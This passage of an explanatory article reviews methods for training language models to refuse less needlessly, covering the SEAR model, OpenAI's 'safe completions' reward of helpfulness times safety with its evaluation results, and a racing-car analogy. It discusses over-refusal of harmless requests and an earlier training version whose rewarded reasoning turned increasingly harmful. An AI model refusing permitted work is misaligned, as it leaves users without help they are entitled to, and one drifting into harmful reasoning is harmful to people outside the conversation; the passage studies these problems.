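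Kim and Kumar therefore mix harmless requests into the training and reward helpful answers to them, which stops the model from refusing everything. They also try to improve the model's judgement, which lowers q for harmless requests. They reward the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. Their model, SEAR, had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models of its class and size that they tested.

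Rewarding harmful reasoning is dangerous. In an earlier version that applied both rewards to the whole text, the reasoning became increasingly harmful. This carried over to harmless requests and made those answers less helpful. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately brought the problem under control.

### OpenAI's safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described the method it had used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, reward each answer to a safety-related request with

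reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. Suppose a full answer to an ambiguous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The general answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the full answer gets 0.3. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety, but its reward is close to 0 because it gives the user so little help.

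A severely harmful answer also earns nothing, so this formula barely separates the worst answer from a useless refusal. The incentive for caution comes from the safe alternative. If that alternative earns 0.6, a full answer is worthwhile only when the chance of a severe violation is below 40%. If the model can produce nothing better than a bare refusal, the reward gives it little reason to avoid a risky full answer.

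The results do not suggest that this happened much. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on ambiguous requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, and stayed about the same on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On a four-point scale, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point for malicious ones.

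Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The failures also became milder. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier model with refusal training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method. That pair still does not isolate the effect of the reward formula, because safe-completion training also changed the example answers the model learned from.

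The results are weaker evidence about needless refusal than they first appear. The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, where the old model was right to refuse and the new one refuses more constructively. The gain on harmless requests was small. The helpfulness scores also exclude unsafe answers and do not measure how often each model refused without good reason.

Researchers are still working on over-refusal in language models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies how training leads models to refuse requests that only sound harmful.

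### How far the comparison with racing goes

A chatbot that refuses a request is roughly like a racing car that follows instead of overtaking, or a road car that stays parked. The remedies are also similar. Rewarding helpful answers corresponds to rewarding passes, improving the chatbot's judgement about requests corresponds to improving the car's skill in traffic, and including harmless requests in the training data corresponds to including well-behaved opponents.

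OpenAI's method depends on partial answers, which are often safer than full answers and more useful than refusals. The comparison with racing fails because a car stuck behind an equally fast rival has no such middle option, unless it can wait for a better corner. A car halfway through a pass is in the most dangerous place it could be.

The evidence of a failure also differs. Gran Turismo records every contact, but a grader sees only the text of an answer and must guess how the user will use it, so the language model learns to avoid what the grader considers harmful. Users can also disguise a dangerous request as an innocent one. Rivals on the track may exploit a timid car, but people probing a chatbot for weaknesses mostly want it to be too bold, and its answer may harm someone outside the conversation. In that respect a chatbot is more like a road car than a racing car, and extra reward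 for helpfulness needs as much care as extra reward for speed.
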